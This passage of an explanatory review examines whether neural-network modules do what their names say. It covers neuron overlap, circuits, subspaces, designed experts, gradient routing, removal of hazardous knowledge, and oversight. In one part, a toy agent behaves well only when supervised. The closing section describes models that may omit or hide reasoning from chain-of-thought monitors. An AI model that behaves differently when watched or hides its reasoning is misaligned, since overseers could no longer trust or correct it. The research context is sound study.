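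They then tested whether the neurons selected for one task affected the others. For example, to test whether neurons selected for subject–verb agreement also matter for pronouns, they would run the model on "Katherine can't help" but give those neurons the activity they have on "Thomas can't help". If the model relies on those neurons to choose between "herself" and "himself", it should make mistakes. Over all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

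| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

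The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has the largest effect and accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

Even so, this is good evidence for selectivity, especially in language. In one example, the researchers asked a model how leaving a rubber band in a hot car changes it. With its language neurons disabled, the model gave correct physics in faulty grammar. With its physical-reasoning neurons disabled, it gave wrong physics in good grammar. (For this demonstration they disabled the top 5% of neurons.)

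"Modular" may still suggest a cleaner division than the overlaps support. Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 12.9% share about 23% of their neurons, so two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from two random lists.

### Shared words, shared answers and the other 99.9%

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings, so the neurons might just reflect a text's topic. To check this, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. They scored each grouping by how well it matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best of four measures of prompt similarity, which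 used a network trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure of prompt similarity.

They also applied the method to GPT-2 small, which can represent the meanings of social and physical words but cannot solve most of the reasoning problems. They found a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. This result is weaker evidence than the comparison of prompts, because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a problem, which left little difference for attribution patching to trace.

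Both controls address the wording of the questions, but tasks might also share neurons because their answers take the same form. Most of the arithmetic tasks end in a number, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a one-word answer. The method examines neurons only at the last token before the answer, where their activity may already depend on the kind of answer that comes next. Csordás and colleagues found that networks share weights according to inputs and outputs, so this possibility is worth checking. Answer form cannot explain all the sharing, because arithmetic and code tasks shared neurons even though many of the code tasks have words as answers. Asking the same physical question in several formats would show how much it explains.

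Selecting so few neurons also limits the conclusion. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with shorter and longer lists.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The division is sharp among the most influential neurons and fades as the lists grow. Some fading is inevitable, since longer lists drawn from a limited pool must overlap more. The effects of ablation also become less specific to a domain as more neurons are altered. In Qwen2.5-32B, altering the top 5% of neurons for a task lowered scores by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. The study did not test whether the selected neurons could perform a task without the rest of the network,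 or look for specialisation among attention heads. It supports the claim that the most influential neurons are specialised, but not that a whole model divides into four parts.

The damage also depended on what replaced the neurons' activity. Using their activity from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers used the neurons' average activity instead, the loss in Qwen2.5-32B shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0 within formal reasoning, and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Losses within a domain were still larger than losses outside it. But the model kept most of its ability without the information these neurons normally carry, so the losses from the first kind of replacement reflect how strongly the neurons can push the model towards a wrong answer more than how much it depends on them.

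### Grammar without a grammar region

The earlier paper *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) set a higher standard. It looked for parts that are sufficient for a task as well as necessary, and compared tasks about the form of language with tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. The formal tasks included making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented word. The functional tasks included naming a country's capital and keeping track of which object is in which box.

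For each task, the researchers searched each of five models with 2 to 8 billion weights for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task almost alone. They ranked the connections by estimated importance and added them in that order until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance while everything outside it received activity from a misleading input. On average, the circuits contained about 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections.

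The median overlap was 0.15 between the circuits for two formal tasks, and 0.11 between those for two functional tasks or for a formal and a functional one. If these models had a distinct region for grammar, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the rest. Every circuit also included every feed-forward layer. Hanna and colleagues call these shared layers a backbone, but removing them from the comparison lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

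A second measure gave a different picture. The researchers took the circuit for one task and tested how well it performed another:

*F* = (*m*_circuit − *m*_corrupted) / (*m*_full − *m*_corrupted)

The three values of *m* are performance with only the circuit intact, with everything corrupted, and with the full model. If these are 50, 20 and 80, then *F* is 0.5, meaning the circuit recovers half of the performance lost to corruption. The median *F* was 0.11 when a formal circuit performed another formal task and 0.14 when a functional circuit performed another functional task, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two cases where the circuit and task were of different types. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group, separate from the functional tasks.

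The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every shared connection equally, while performance depends on whether the circuits share the important ones. This is a reason to trust performance more, as Hanna and colleagues do. But an *F* of only 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit is nearly useless for other formal tasks, so calling it "the grammar module" would be wrong.

Han and colleagues found a much clearer separation for language, possibly in part because of the tasks they chose. Three of their eight language tasks test the same rule, that "this" goes with a singular noun and "these" with a plural, which should raise the average overlap. Their models were also larger, and their lists of neurons were very selective. When the lists include the top 5% of neurons, the overlaps are 14.1% and 10.2%, similar to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found, although Hanna and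 colleagues counted connections rather than neurons.

### Functions that share every neuron

Both studies look for lists of neurons or connections. A function might instead occupy a subspace, which is a set of directions in the network's activity that may be spread over many neurons. Suppose that two neurons carry two quantities, *a* and *b*, as follows:

*n*₁ = *a* + *b*, *n*₂ = *a* − *b*

The two quantities can be separated, even though disabling either neuron damages both and makes the network seem to have no separate parts. Half the sum of the two neurons is *a*, and half the difference is *b*. An experimenter can therefore remove *a* without changing *b* by setting *a* to zero and converting back, which leaves *n*₁ = *b* and *n*₂ = −*b*.

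Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels of separation, each of which includes the one before.

- Separation by neuron means that the two functions use different neurons.
- Separation by rotation means that the functions use directions at right angles to each other, as in the example above.
- Separation by a general linear map allows directions at other angles. If *n*₁ = *a* + *b* and *n*₂ = *b*, no rotation separates the quantities, but subtracting *n*₂ from *n*₁ gives *a*.

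A linear map can also stretch some directions much more than others, so the researchers limited how uneven the stretching could be. At each level, they trained the map so that one subspace contained enough information for task A and another enough for task B, with a third for everything else. They then ablated each subspace in turn on new trials.

They summarised the results with a double-dissociation index:

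DDI = max(0, smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss)

One set of networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, normally with about 87% accuracy on each. Disabling the motion subspace lowered accuracy by about 36 points on motion and 4 on colour. Guessing would get half of these trials right, so this removed nearly all of the networks' ability to judge motion. Disabling the colour subspace lowered accuracy by about 31 points on colour and 3 on motion. The index is therefore about 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27. Neither choosing neurons nor rotating the activity produced an index much above zero.

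Saha and colleagues analyzed a network of 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks. It used the tanh function, which squeezes each neuron's activity into the range from −1 to 1, and earlier researchers had concluded that such networks lack modular structure. One task was to respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. When neurons were assigned to these two tasks by how much their activity varied in each, the index was 0.00. A learned search for a better assignment raised it only to 0.08. Rotation raised it to 0.37 and the general linear map to 0.47. In a similar network that used the softplus function instead of tanh, the index was already 0.59 for single neurons.

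Ablating individual neurons can therefore miss a real division between functions. Engineers can still use the division, because the map gives them a way to disable one function and keep the other. But the division doesn't correspond to a particular region of the network, so disabling a block of neurons chosen for convenience will damage both functions.

The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Saha and colleagues separated content and style into different subspaces in image models, and did the same for grammar and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They tested each subspace by checking whether the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence shared the intended property. In GPT-2 XL, the grammar subspace was far better than the meaning subspace at finding sentences with the same structure, and the meaning subspace was better at finding paraphrases. Only sorting neurons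 into groups gave no such advantage.

Retrieval shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately. The distinction matters in the motion and colour networks, where researchers using an older method found a single direction for each property that explained about 77% of the variation in motion and 76% in colour. Yet removing either direction lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Saha and colleagues themselves propose testing for separate use by removing the content subspace and checking whether a model loses its ability to recognise objects but can still judge textures.

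### Can a search manufacture a module?

Anyone who examines enough groups of neurons will find some that look selective by chance, as with Juola and Plunkett's 1,065 lesions. Learned maps make this problem worse because training adjusts them towards the separation that the researcher hopes to find.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Analyses that were standard at the time found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. The paper warns that methods for explaining neural networks, including some that intervene on the networks, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations.

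Statistical corrections help when a search has a fixed list of candidates. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) pairs each candidate feature with an artificial decoy that has similar statistics but no connection of its own to the task, and keeps only the features that clearly beat their decoys. In one case it kept 129 features, and the expected share of false discoveries was at most 10%. Hod and colleagues compared their clusters with random groups and corrected for the number of tests they ran.

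A learned map has no such list, so Saha and colleagues tested their method with two controls. In ten motion and colour networks, they compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts in random directions. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers. The index averaged 0.261 for the real maps, 0.0009 for the random maps and 0.010 for the maps trained on shuffled answers. Shuffling the answers is the more demanding control because those maps went through the same search and still did not produce a convincing division.

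They also tried to separate tasks that ought to use the same parts of the network, such as comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing the same stimuli with a delay between them. In the tanh network, the index for such pairs never rose above 0.002. This comparison is useful because the 0.47 for the unrelated tasks was the best result over several settings, and the same choice of settings did not produce a high index for the related pairs.

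The increase from one level to the next is less informative than these comparisons because the general linear map had a built-in advantage over rotation. Its training started from the best rotation, and the researchers kept whichever version did best on an approximate form of the index. This did not guarantee a higher score in the final tests on new trials. In the softplus network, the general linear map scored slightly lower than rotation (0.70 against 0.73).

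New trials of the same task can show that a map has fitted accidents in its training data, but not that its name is right. Testing on different tasks is a better check of the name. Han and colleagues did this when they selected neurons with one task and measured the damage to another. They also reassigned the tasks to the four domains at random 10,000 times, and these groupings almost never matched the difference in overlap found with the real one. That difference is therefore unlikely to be due to a lucky grouping, but another sensible grouping, such as by the form of the answers, might do as well.

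Random controls also have to match the selected neurons in properties that could affect the result, such as how active they are. Hanna and colleagues give the example of a study that identified a "language network" by choosing the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Some neurons in language models are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, and a search for large differences tends to pick them. Setting them to zero can ruin a model's performance on almost anything, so a comparison with ordinary random neurons would make the selected group look important without showing that it is specialised for language. A fairer comparison would use equally active neurons and include tasks that have little to do with language. Researchers could also choose and name the group before running the test, as Salomone and colleagues did with the expert families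 in Command A+.

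## What makes a designed module take on a job of its own?

Developers can train a network so that a module they designed takes on a particular job, instead of searching the finished network for specialised parts. Béna and Goodman showed with a two-module network that separate wiring doesn't guarantee this, but their other experiments identify conditions that help. Other researchers have tried to control directly which data each module processes or learns from. These modules often matter mainly for their named job, but it is much harder to stop the rest of the network from learning that job too.

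### Few connections and few neurons

In the two-module network, each module only needs to pass the other a single bit. *Q*, the index of how separate the wiring is, can look high even when the modules are free to exchange much more than this. Rearranging the formula for *Q* gives *p*, the share of possible connections between the modules that are present:

*p* = (1 − 2*Q*) / (1 + 2*Q*)

A *Q* of 0.35 is 70% of the maximum, but about 18% of the possible connections between modules are still present. With 25 neurons in each module, that is about 110 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. These can carry far more than one bit, and nothing in the training discourages their use. To raise *Q* to 0.49, an engineer would have to remove all but about six of the 110.

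Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by how much more closely each module is linked to one digit than to the other. When they used a fresh network to read the digits from one module's activity, they rescaled its accuracy so that guessing, which is right 10% of the time, scores 0 and perfect reading scores 1:

score = (accuracy − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1)

Suppose the fresh network reads the first digit from module A with 91% accuracy and the second digit with 37%. The scores are 0.9 and 0.3, a difference of 0.6. If module B shows the opposite pattern, the specialisation of the whole network is 0.6. If the fresh network can read both digits perfectly from both modules, the specialisation is 0. A low value may therefore mean that each module does its named job and the other module's too.

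The modules specialised more when the two inputs were unrelated. When the two digits were often the same, one digit revealed a lot about the other, so there was less to gain from dividing the work. The modules also specialised more when each received letters from a different part of the alphabet, presumably because learning to read one set of letters helped less with reading the other.

Scarce resources helped as well. When each module received its own image, the number of connections between the modules mattered most. When both modules received both images, the number of neurons mattered most, and the modules divided the digits between them only once each was too small to read both. A narrow layer of five neurons before the output also raised specialisation, possibly because it stopped the output layer from doing part of the modules' work. (The flexible *count* module that learned to recognise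 objects for itself shows what can happen without such a limit.)

Giving each module its own output had the opposite effect. The network used the answer from whichever module produced the largest value, and often one module made every decision, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that making the decision and supplying context for it are arguably different jobs, but on their measures this arrangement appears only as a lack of specialisation.

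The division of work also changed within a single run of two to five steps. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation fell sharply as soon as they communicated. With noisy images, specialisation kept falling because each step brought new information that was useful to exchange. When only one digit had appeared so far, both modules began to specialise on it. A module can therefore match its label at one step but not the next, and a test at a single step would miss the change.

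The network became more accurate as the number of connections grew. Developers of language models want accuracy, so instead of limiting connections, they have looked for other ways to give modules separate jobs.

### Experts trained on labelled sentences

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built language models with four experts in each layer, named for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They made four copies of every layer of an existing model, such as Llama-3.2-1B, and added routers that send each token to one of the copies. The copies start out identical, so at first they differ only in name.

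Training then has three stages:

1. Only the experts learn, from about 3,000 worked answers. Another language model, GPT-4o, has already assigned each sentence in these answers to one of the four experts.
2. Only the routers learn, from the same answers.
3. The whole model learns end to end from 939,000 ordinary examples, with no assignments.

The router kept sending the same kinds of text to the same experts throughout the last stage, although nothing in that stage required it to. A small amount of labelled data at the start was enough to set this lasting pattern.

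Removing the logic expert caused a large drop in accuracy on two sets of maths problems, while removing the social expert slightly raised it. This is good evidence that the model uses its logic expert for maths. The evidence for selectivity is weaker. None of the four main benchmarks mainly tests social reasoning, so these ablations could not show that the social expert matters for social reasoning or that the logic expert doesn't. On some broader groups of questions, the experts' contributions overlapped. Removing the language expert lowered scores on nearly everything, which is expected because it handles most text in the early layers. This makes it hard to tell what else that expert does.

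Two further tests bear on whether the experts' labels describe what they do. People had rated 1,000 short sentences for how much each was about someone's mental state, and these ratings correlated at 0.7 with the router's preference for the social expert. This shows what the router responds to, but not what the expert computes. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for specialised units with tests adapted from neuroscience. Language-selective units were most common in the language expert in the early layers, but in the world expert in later layers. The test for social reasoning did not clearly pick out the social expert, although it used only ten pairs of examples. Such tests can favour neurons that are just very active, but the language result still counts against the claim that only the language expert processes language.

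The table compares accuracy for three versions of each model, all trained on the same data. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description of everyday events.

| Base model | Version | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary model | 36.8% | 29.7% | 30.4% | 58.4% |
| | Four experts, no assigned jobs | 30.5% | 27.1% | 27.4% | 56.2% |
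| | Four named experts | 34.7% | 31.2% | 29.8% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary model | 58.0% | 48.6% | 44.1% | 68.9% |
| | Four experts, no assigned jobs | 51.6% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 67.3% |
| | Four named experts | 57.2% | 45.4% | 42.0% | 67.4% |

Assigning jobs helped most with maths. But the larger model with named experts did slightly worse than the ordinary model on all four tests, despite having four times as many weights in its layers.

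The recipe also fails in some designs. When the experts shared each layer's attention, as in a standard mixture-of-experts model, it produced the intended division of work in a model based on Llama-3.2-1B, but not in the models with 1.7 or 3 billion weights. A developer could therefore follow every step, use the same four names and get experts that don't match their names.

### Documents instead of categories

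Labelling sentences also requires someone to choose the categories. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) avoids this by using document boundaries, since the text within a document usually concerns one subject. Its model, also called EMO, has 128 experts in each layer. One is always on, and the router chooses among the others. For each training document, the router's probabilities are averaged over all the tokens, and the *d* experts with the highest averages form a pool. The router must then choose the experts for every token in that document from this pool. The value of *d* is picked at random for each document, so the model learns to work with pools of many sizes.

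The pools conflict with the usual correction, which spreads tokens evenly over the experts. When the correction applies to only a few documents at a time, it splits subjects across experts. EMO's training therefore applies it over a much larger set of documents.

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict using Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. They measured the share of each expert's tokens that came from its most common language, then averaged these shares across experts. For example, if one expert's tokens are 90% German and another's are 50% Korean, the average is 70%. When the correction applied to one sequence of text at a time, experts could specialise only if some of them were underused. Applying it to more sequences at once largely removed this trade-off.

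They also tested assigning the jobs completely. Each language received four of the 32 experts, and every token had to go to the experts for its language. This gave the worst predictions, while letting the router learn freely gave better ones. The best predictions came from assigning only about half of the tokens, those easiest to identify by language, and letting the router place the rest. Digits, punctuation and names appear in every language, so tying them to one language's experts makes several groups learn the same thing. If this holds more generally, requiring a module to handle everything in its domain will make the system perform worse.

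In FlexOlmo, a 2025 system, the developers fix the domains in advance, train separate experts on data from them, and merge the experts into one model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such experts can work on their own, but argue that fixing the domains in advance makes the model less flexible and limits its overall performance.

In EMO's main test, the researchers kept only the experts most relevant to a domain, such as maths or history, and deleted the others. Keeping 32 of the 128 experts lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 in a standard model trained on the same data. Keeping 16 lowered it by about 3 points, compared with about 15. The researchers could choose the experts from as few as five examples. The complete EMO model did slightly worse than the standard model on four of five groups of tests, including GSM8K (12.0% against 13.9%), and slightly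 better on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%).

Unlike ablation, isolated use shows that the selected experts, together with the attention layers and the always-on expert, are enough for a domain, not that the complete model needs them. The 96 deleted experts might also be able to answer maths questions. If so, "the maths experts" would fairly describe what the other 32 can do, but it would be a poor guide to where the model's mathematical ability lies. The performance of random subsets fell quickly to chance as they shrank, so a small arbitrary set isn't enough, but this doesn't rule out a set as large as the remaining 96. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off particular subsets, such as those for gambling or adult content, only as a future use.

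Some evidence suggests that the complete model uses a selected subset of its experts. Training 32 experts further and putting them back among the other 96 improved the complete model, though not to the level of the subset alone. The evidence for selectivity is that EMO routed different kinds of web document to much more distinct sets of experts than the standard model did, especially in the later layers.

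### Choosing which weights learn

Choosing which module processes a text does not control what the rest of the network learns from it. In an ordinary training step, every weight that helped to produce the answer can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed the training step itself. Let *g* be a weight's gradient, which measures how much the error would grow if the weight increased slightly. Training normally moves the weight *θ* a small distance against its gradient. In the simplest form of gradient routing, a mask *m*, which depends on the training example *x*, first multiplies the gradient:

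*θ* ← *θ* − *η* · *m*(*x*) · *g*

Here *η* sets the size of the step. The example updates the weight as usual if *m* is 1 and leaves it unchanged if *m* is 0. Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to the signals that pass backwards between layers during training, which also controls what the weights learn. The masks affect only learning, so the whole network still helps produce each answer.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses an image of a digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the image. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 only the last 16. A new decoder that received only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

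Giving a module its own training data is not enough to limit it to its own job. When the researchers trained a network only on the digits 5 to 9, its 32-number encoding also contained enough information to reconstruct 0 to 4, which it had never seen. Digits presumably share strokes and curves, so an encoding for some of them also works for the others. To separate the two groups of digits cleanly, the researchers also penalised the network for large values in its encoding.

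The same method gave a less clear result in a language model with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers chose 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and routed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. When they deleted those neurons, the loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The deletion initially did more harm outside biology because the rest of the network had come to rely on those neurons for other things. The network adjusted during brief further training on web text and then on two of the biology texts. Afterwards, the loss was only 0.03 above its original level on web text but 0.18 above it on biology, so the model still had a weakness in biology.

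Gradient routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a small grid. In only some episodes could the supervisor tell which of the two the agent had reached, and the agent could detect which episodes these were. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost when supervised and to go to nearby ghosts when not. The researchers then gave the agent a diamond expert and a ghost expert, and used each supervised episode to train only the expert for the square the agent had reached. Using the diamond expert alone produced better behaviour than the other methods, even with supervision as low as 1%. In this toy setting, the two labels were useful for control because choosing an expert also changed what the agent did in unsupervised episodes.

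### What the rest of the network learns

Deleting a module removes an ability only if no other part has it. Cloud and colleagues examined this with a small model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. Some of the forest stories had no label, so training treated them as ordinary stories.

DEMix is a stricter design than gradient routing, in which one expert processes only the labelled forest stories and another processes everything else. Unless every forest story had a label, deleting DEMix's forest expert did not make the model worse at forest stories, because the other expert had learned about forests from the unlabelled ones. Gradient routing removed more of the ability, and with incomplete labels it did better than training a new model without the labelled stories. However, gradient routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the harm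 grew with the amount of routed data.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call absorption. With gradient routing, the neurons assigned to forests also help process unlabelled stories. If these neurons already predict the forest-related words well, little error remains for the other weights to learn from. In DEMix, the forest expert never processes an unlabelled story, so the other expert has to learn about forests itself. Keeping modules strictly apart can therefore make an exclusivity claim less likely to be true.

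*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and measured how much the rest of the network learns. The researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, and assigned one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer to Spanish. Labelled Spanish stories changed only the weights of those heads and neurons. For some of the English stories, the researchers set those weights to zero so that the model learned to work without them.

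They left a share of the Spanish stories unlabelled, deleted the Spanish weights after training, and measured the model's loss on Spanish. Then they worked out how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. In one run, the model had seen 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, and the remaining weights knew as much as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. The ratio is

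965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

A ratio of 1 would mean the rest of the network had learned everything it could learn from the unlabelled text. The ratio stayed below about 0.02 even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, in a comparison of models with 8 to 64 million weights. The exclusivity claim was therefore nearly true in this case, although Spanish and English are easier to separate than most pairs of subjects.

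Biology is a harder case, because a model also learns it from articles about medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, deleted its biology weights, and retrained it on text that was half biology. If the remaining weights still held much knowledge of biology, the model should have recovered quickly. The table shows how much biology text different models needed to match an ordinary model. RMU is an existing method that alters a trained model so that its internal activity on unwanted topics becomes useless.

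| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Training without biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Routing biology to assigned weights, then deleting them | 92 million tokens |

After the deletion, the model was about as slow to relearn biology as one that had never seen a biology article. Part of the delay may come from the model being slightly worse in general. The later stages of its recovery looked the same as those of an equally weak model trained without biology articles. The method needs about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues measured prediction error in small models rather than any dangerous ability.

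*Gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM) extend the idea to several removable modules in one model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that a single GRAM training run can replace many separate models, each trained with a different set of data left out. GRAM closely matched such models at all the sizes tested.

These methods apply while a model is first learning. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to move knowledge into new modules after a model had learned it, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Their method, REX, starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model with 26 to 35 billion weights and adds eight experts to each layer. The new experts are copies of the ones the model uses most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. Further training updates the routers on both kinds of text, but updates the new experts only on hazardous text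 and the original experts only on ordinary text. The new experts are switched off during training on ordinary text. The developers can then delete the new experts before releasing the model.

Jin and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity separately, using multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help an attacker, where guessing would score 25%. In a model called Intern-S2, deleting the new biology experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%. General knowledge was about the same after either deletion. This comparison is strong evidence that the new experts matter selectively for hazardous biology.

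The same result refutes the exclusivity claim. The model scored 54.4 points above chance before the deletion and 39.3 points above chance afterwards, so nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing survived in the original experts and in shared parts such as attention. REX therefore includes a second step, which applies a light form of RMU to the remaining weights. The next table shows scores on the hazardous questions after that step. For the last column, the researchers trained the complete model on ordinary instructions and then deleted the new experts.

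| Subject and model | Original model | With new experts | Without them | Without them, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 41.3% |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6% | 46.5% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | 29.8% |
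| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8% | 38.9% | 29.4% | 34.0% |

In Qwen3.5, putting the new biology experts back raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues conclude that these experts store the knowledge. The experts clearly do, but the low score without them doesn't show that the rest of the model lacks it, because RMU can hide knowledge without erasing it.

The further training helps to separate these possibilities because the researchers had removed the life-science material from it. A model that no longer knew the biology should therefore have learned little of it. Yet Intern-S2's score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, which gave it about half of the original model's advantage over guessing. Much of the knowledge was probably still in the remaining weights. REX still limited this recovery far better than RMU alone, with which Intern-S2 returned to 82.0%. In cybersecurity, the scores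 without the new experts stayed within 9 points of chance.

Deleting the new experts usually did little harm to other abilities. It lowered MMLU scores by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, and most of the total decline in the biology models was in biology and health subjects. But in Gemma 4, deleting the cybersecurity experts lowered scores by 9.5 points on both the hazardous questions and school maths. After further training, the loss in maths was only 2.2 points. The experts added for cybersecurity had apparently also become useful for arithmetic.

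## What evidence would justify relying on a module's name in oversight?

Several proposals for making AI safe depend on one part of a system doing what its name describes. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", in which a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification. The proof holds only relative to the world model. If a learned world model of a chemical plant leaves out one way a pump can fail, the verifier can produce a flawless proof that doesn't cover that failure.

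In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It separates a world model, which generates theories to explain data, from an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. For the system to work as intended, each part must compute what its description says, and neither may choose its answers for the effect they will have on people. Separating the two parts does not establish that either condition holds.

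Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to describe how its software components build on or feed into one another. It also requires test reports, but not specifically evidence that each component does the job described. The developers of the imaginary assistant could accurately document how its planner, harm checker and final module connect, while still using three labels that nobody has tested.

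Overseers also rely on the label "reasoning", which developers give to the chain of thought that many language models write before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as how well an overseer can identify aspects of the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm, so the text can be useful without being a faithful record. But a model may leave out important steps if it can solve the problem without writing anything down, or hide them if it can control what it writes. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, used these two abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard the text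 is to rely on. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. They expect the text to become less reliable as models become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that support monitorability are already weakening. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes tracking five conditions, all of which have to hold, with a separate indicator for each.

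### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies evidence about a network's parts by the causal question it can answer, using a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The paper's main example is a model that refuses harmful requests, so it applies easily to the harm checker.

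| Level | Question | What a "yes" establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Is the checker's number higher when the assistant refuses? | The number predicts refusals | Whether the number has any effect on them |
| Intervention | Does changing the number change how often the assistant refuses? | The number affects refusals on requests like those tested | Whether other parts can also cause refusals, and whether the result holds for new kinds of request |
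| Counterfactual | Would a higher number have stopped this harmful request, which got through? | The number would have made the difference in this case | Whether it would in other cases |

Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. An engineer who only reads the checker's log has only associations, however many months the log covers. Routing statistics, for example, failed to predict the effect of disabling an expert. Engmann and colleagues cite two older examples. Researchers had treated attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each part of its input, as explanations of its predictions, but these weights did not predict the effect of altering the corresponding inputs. Researchers had also used maps of the input features that supposedly mattered to a network, but randomising the network's weights left some of these maps intact.

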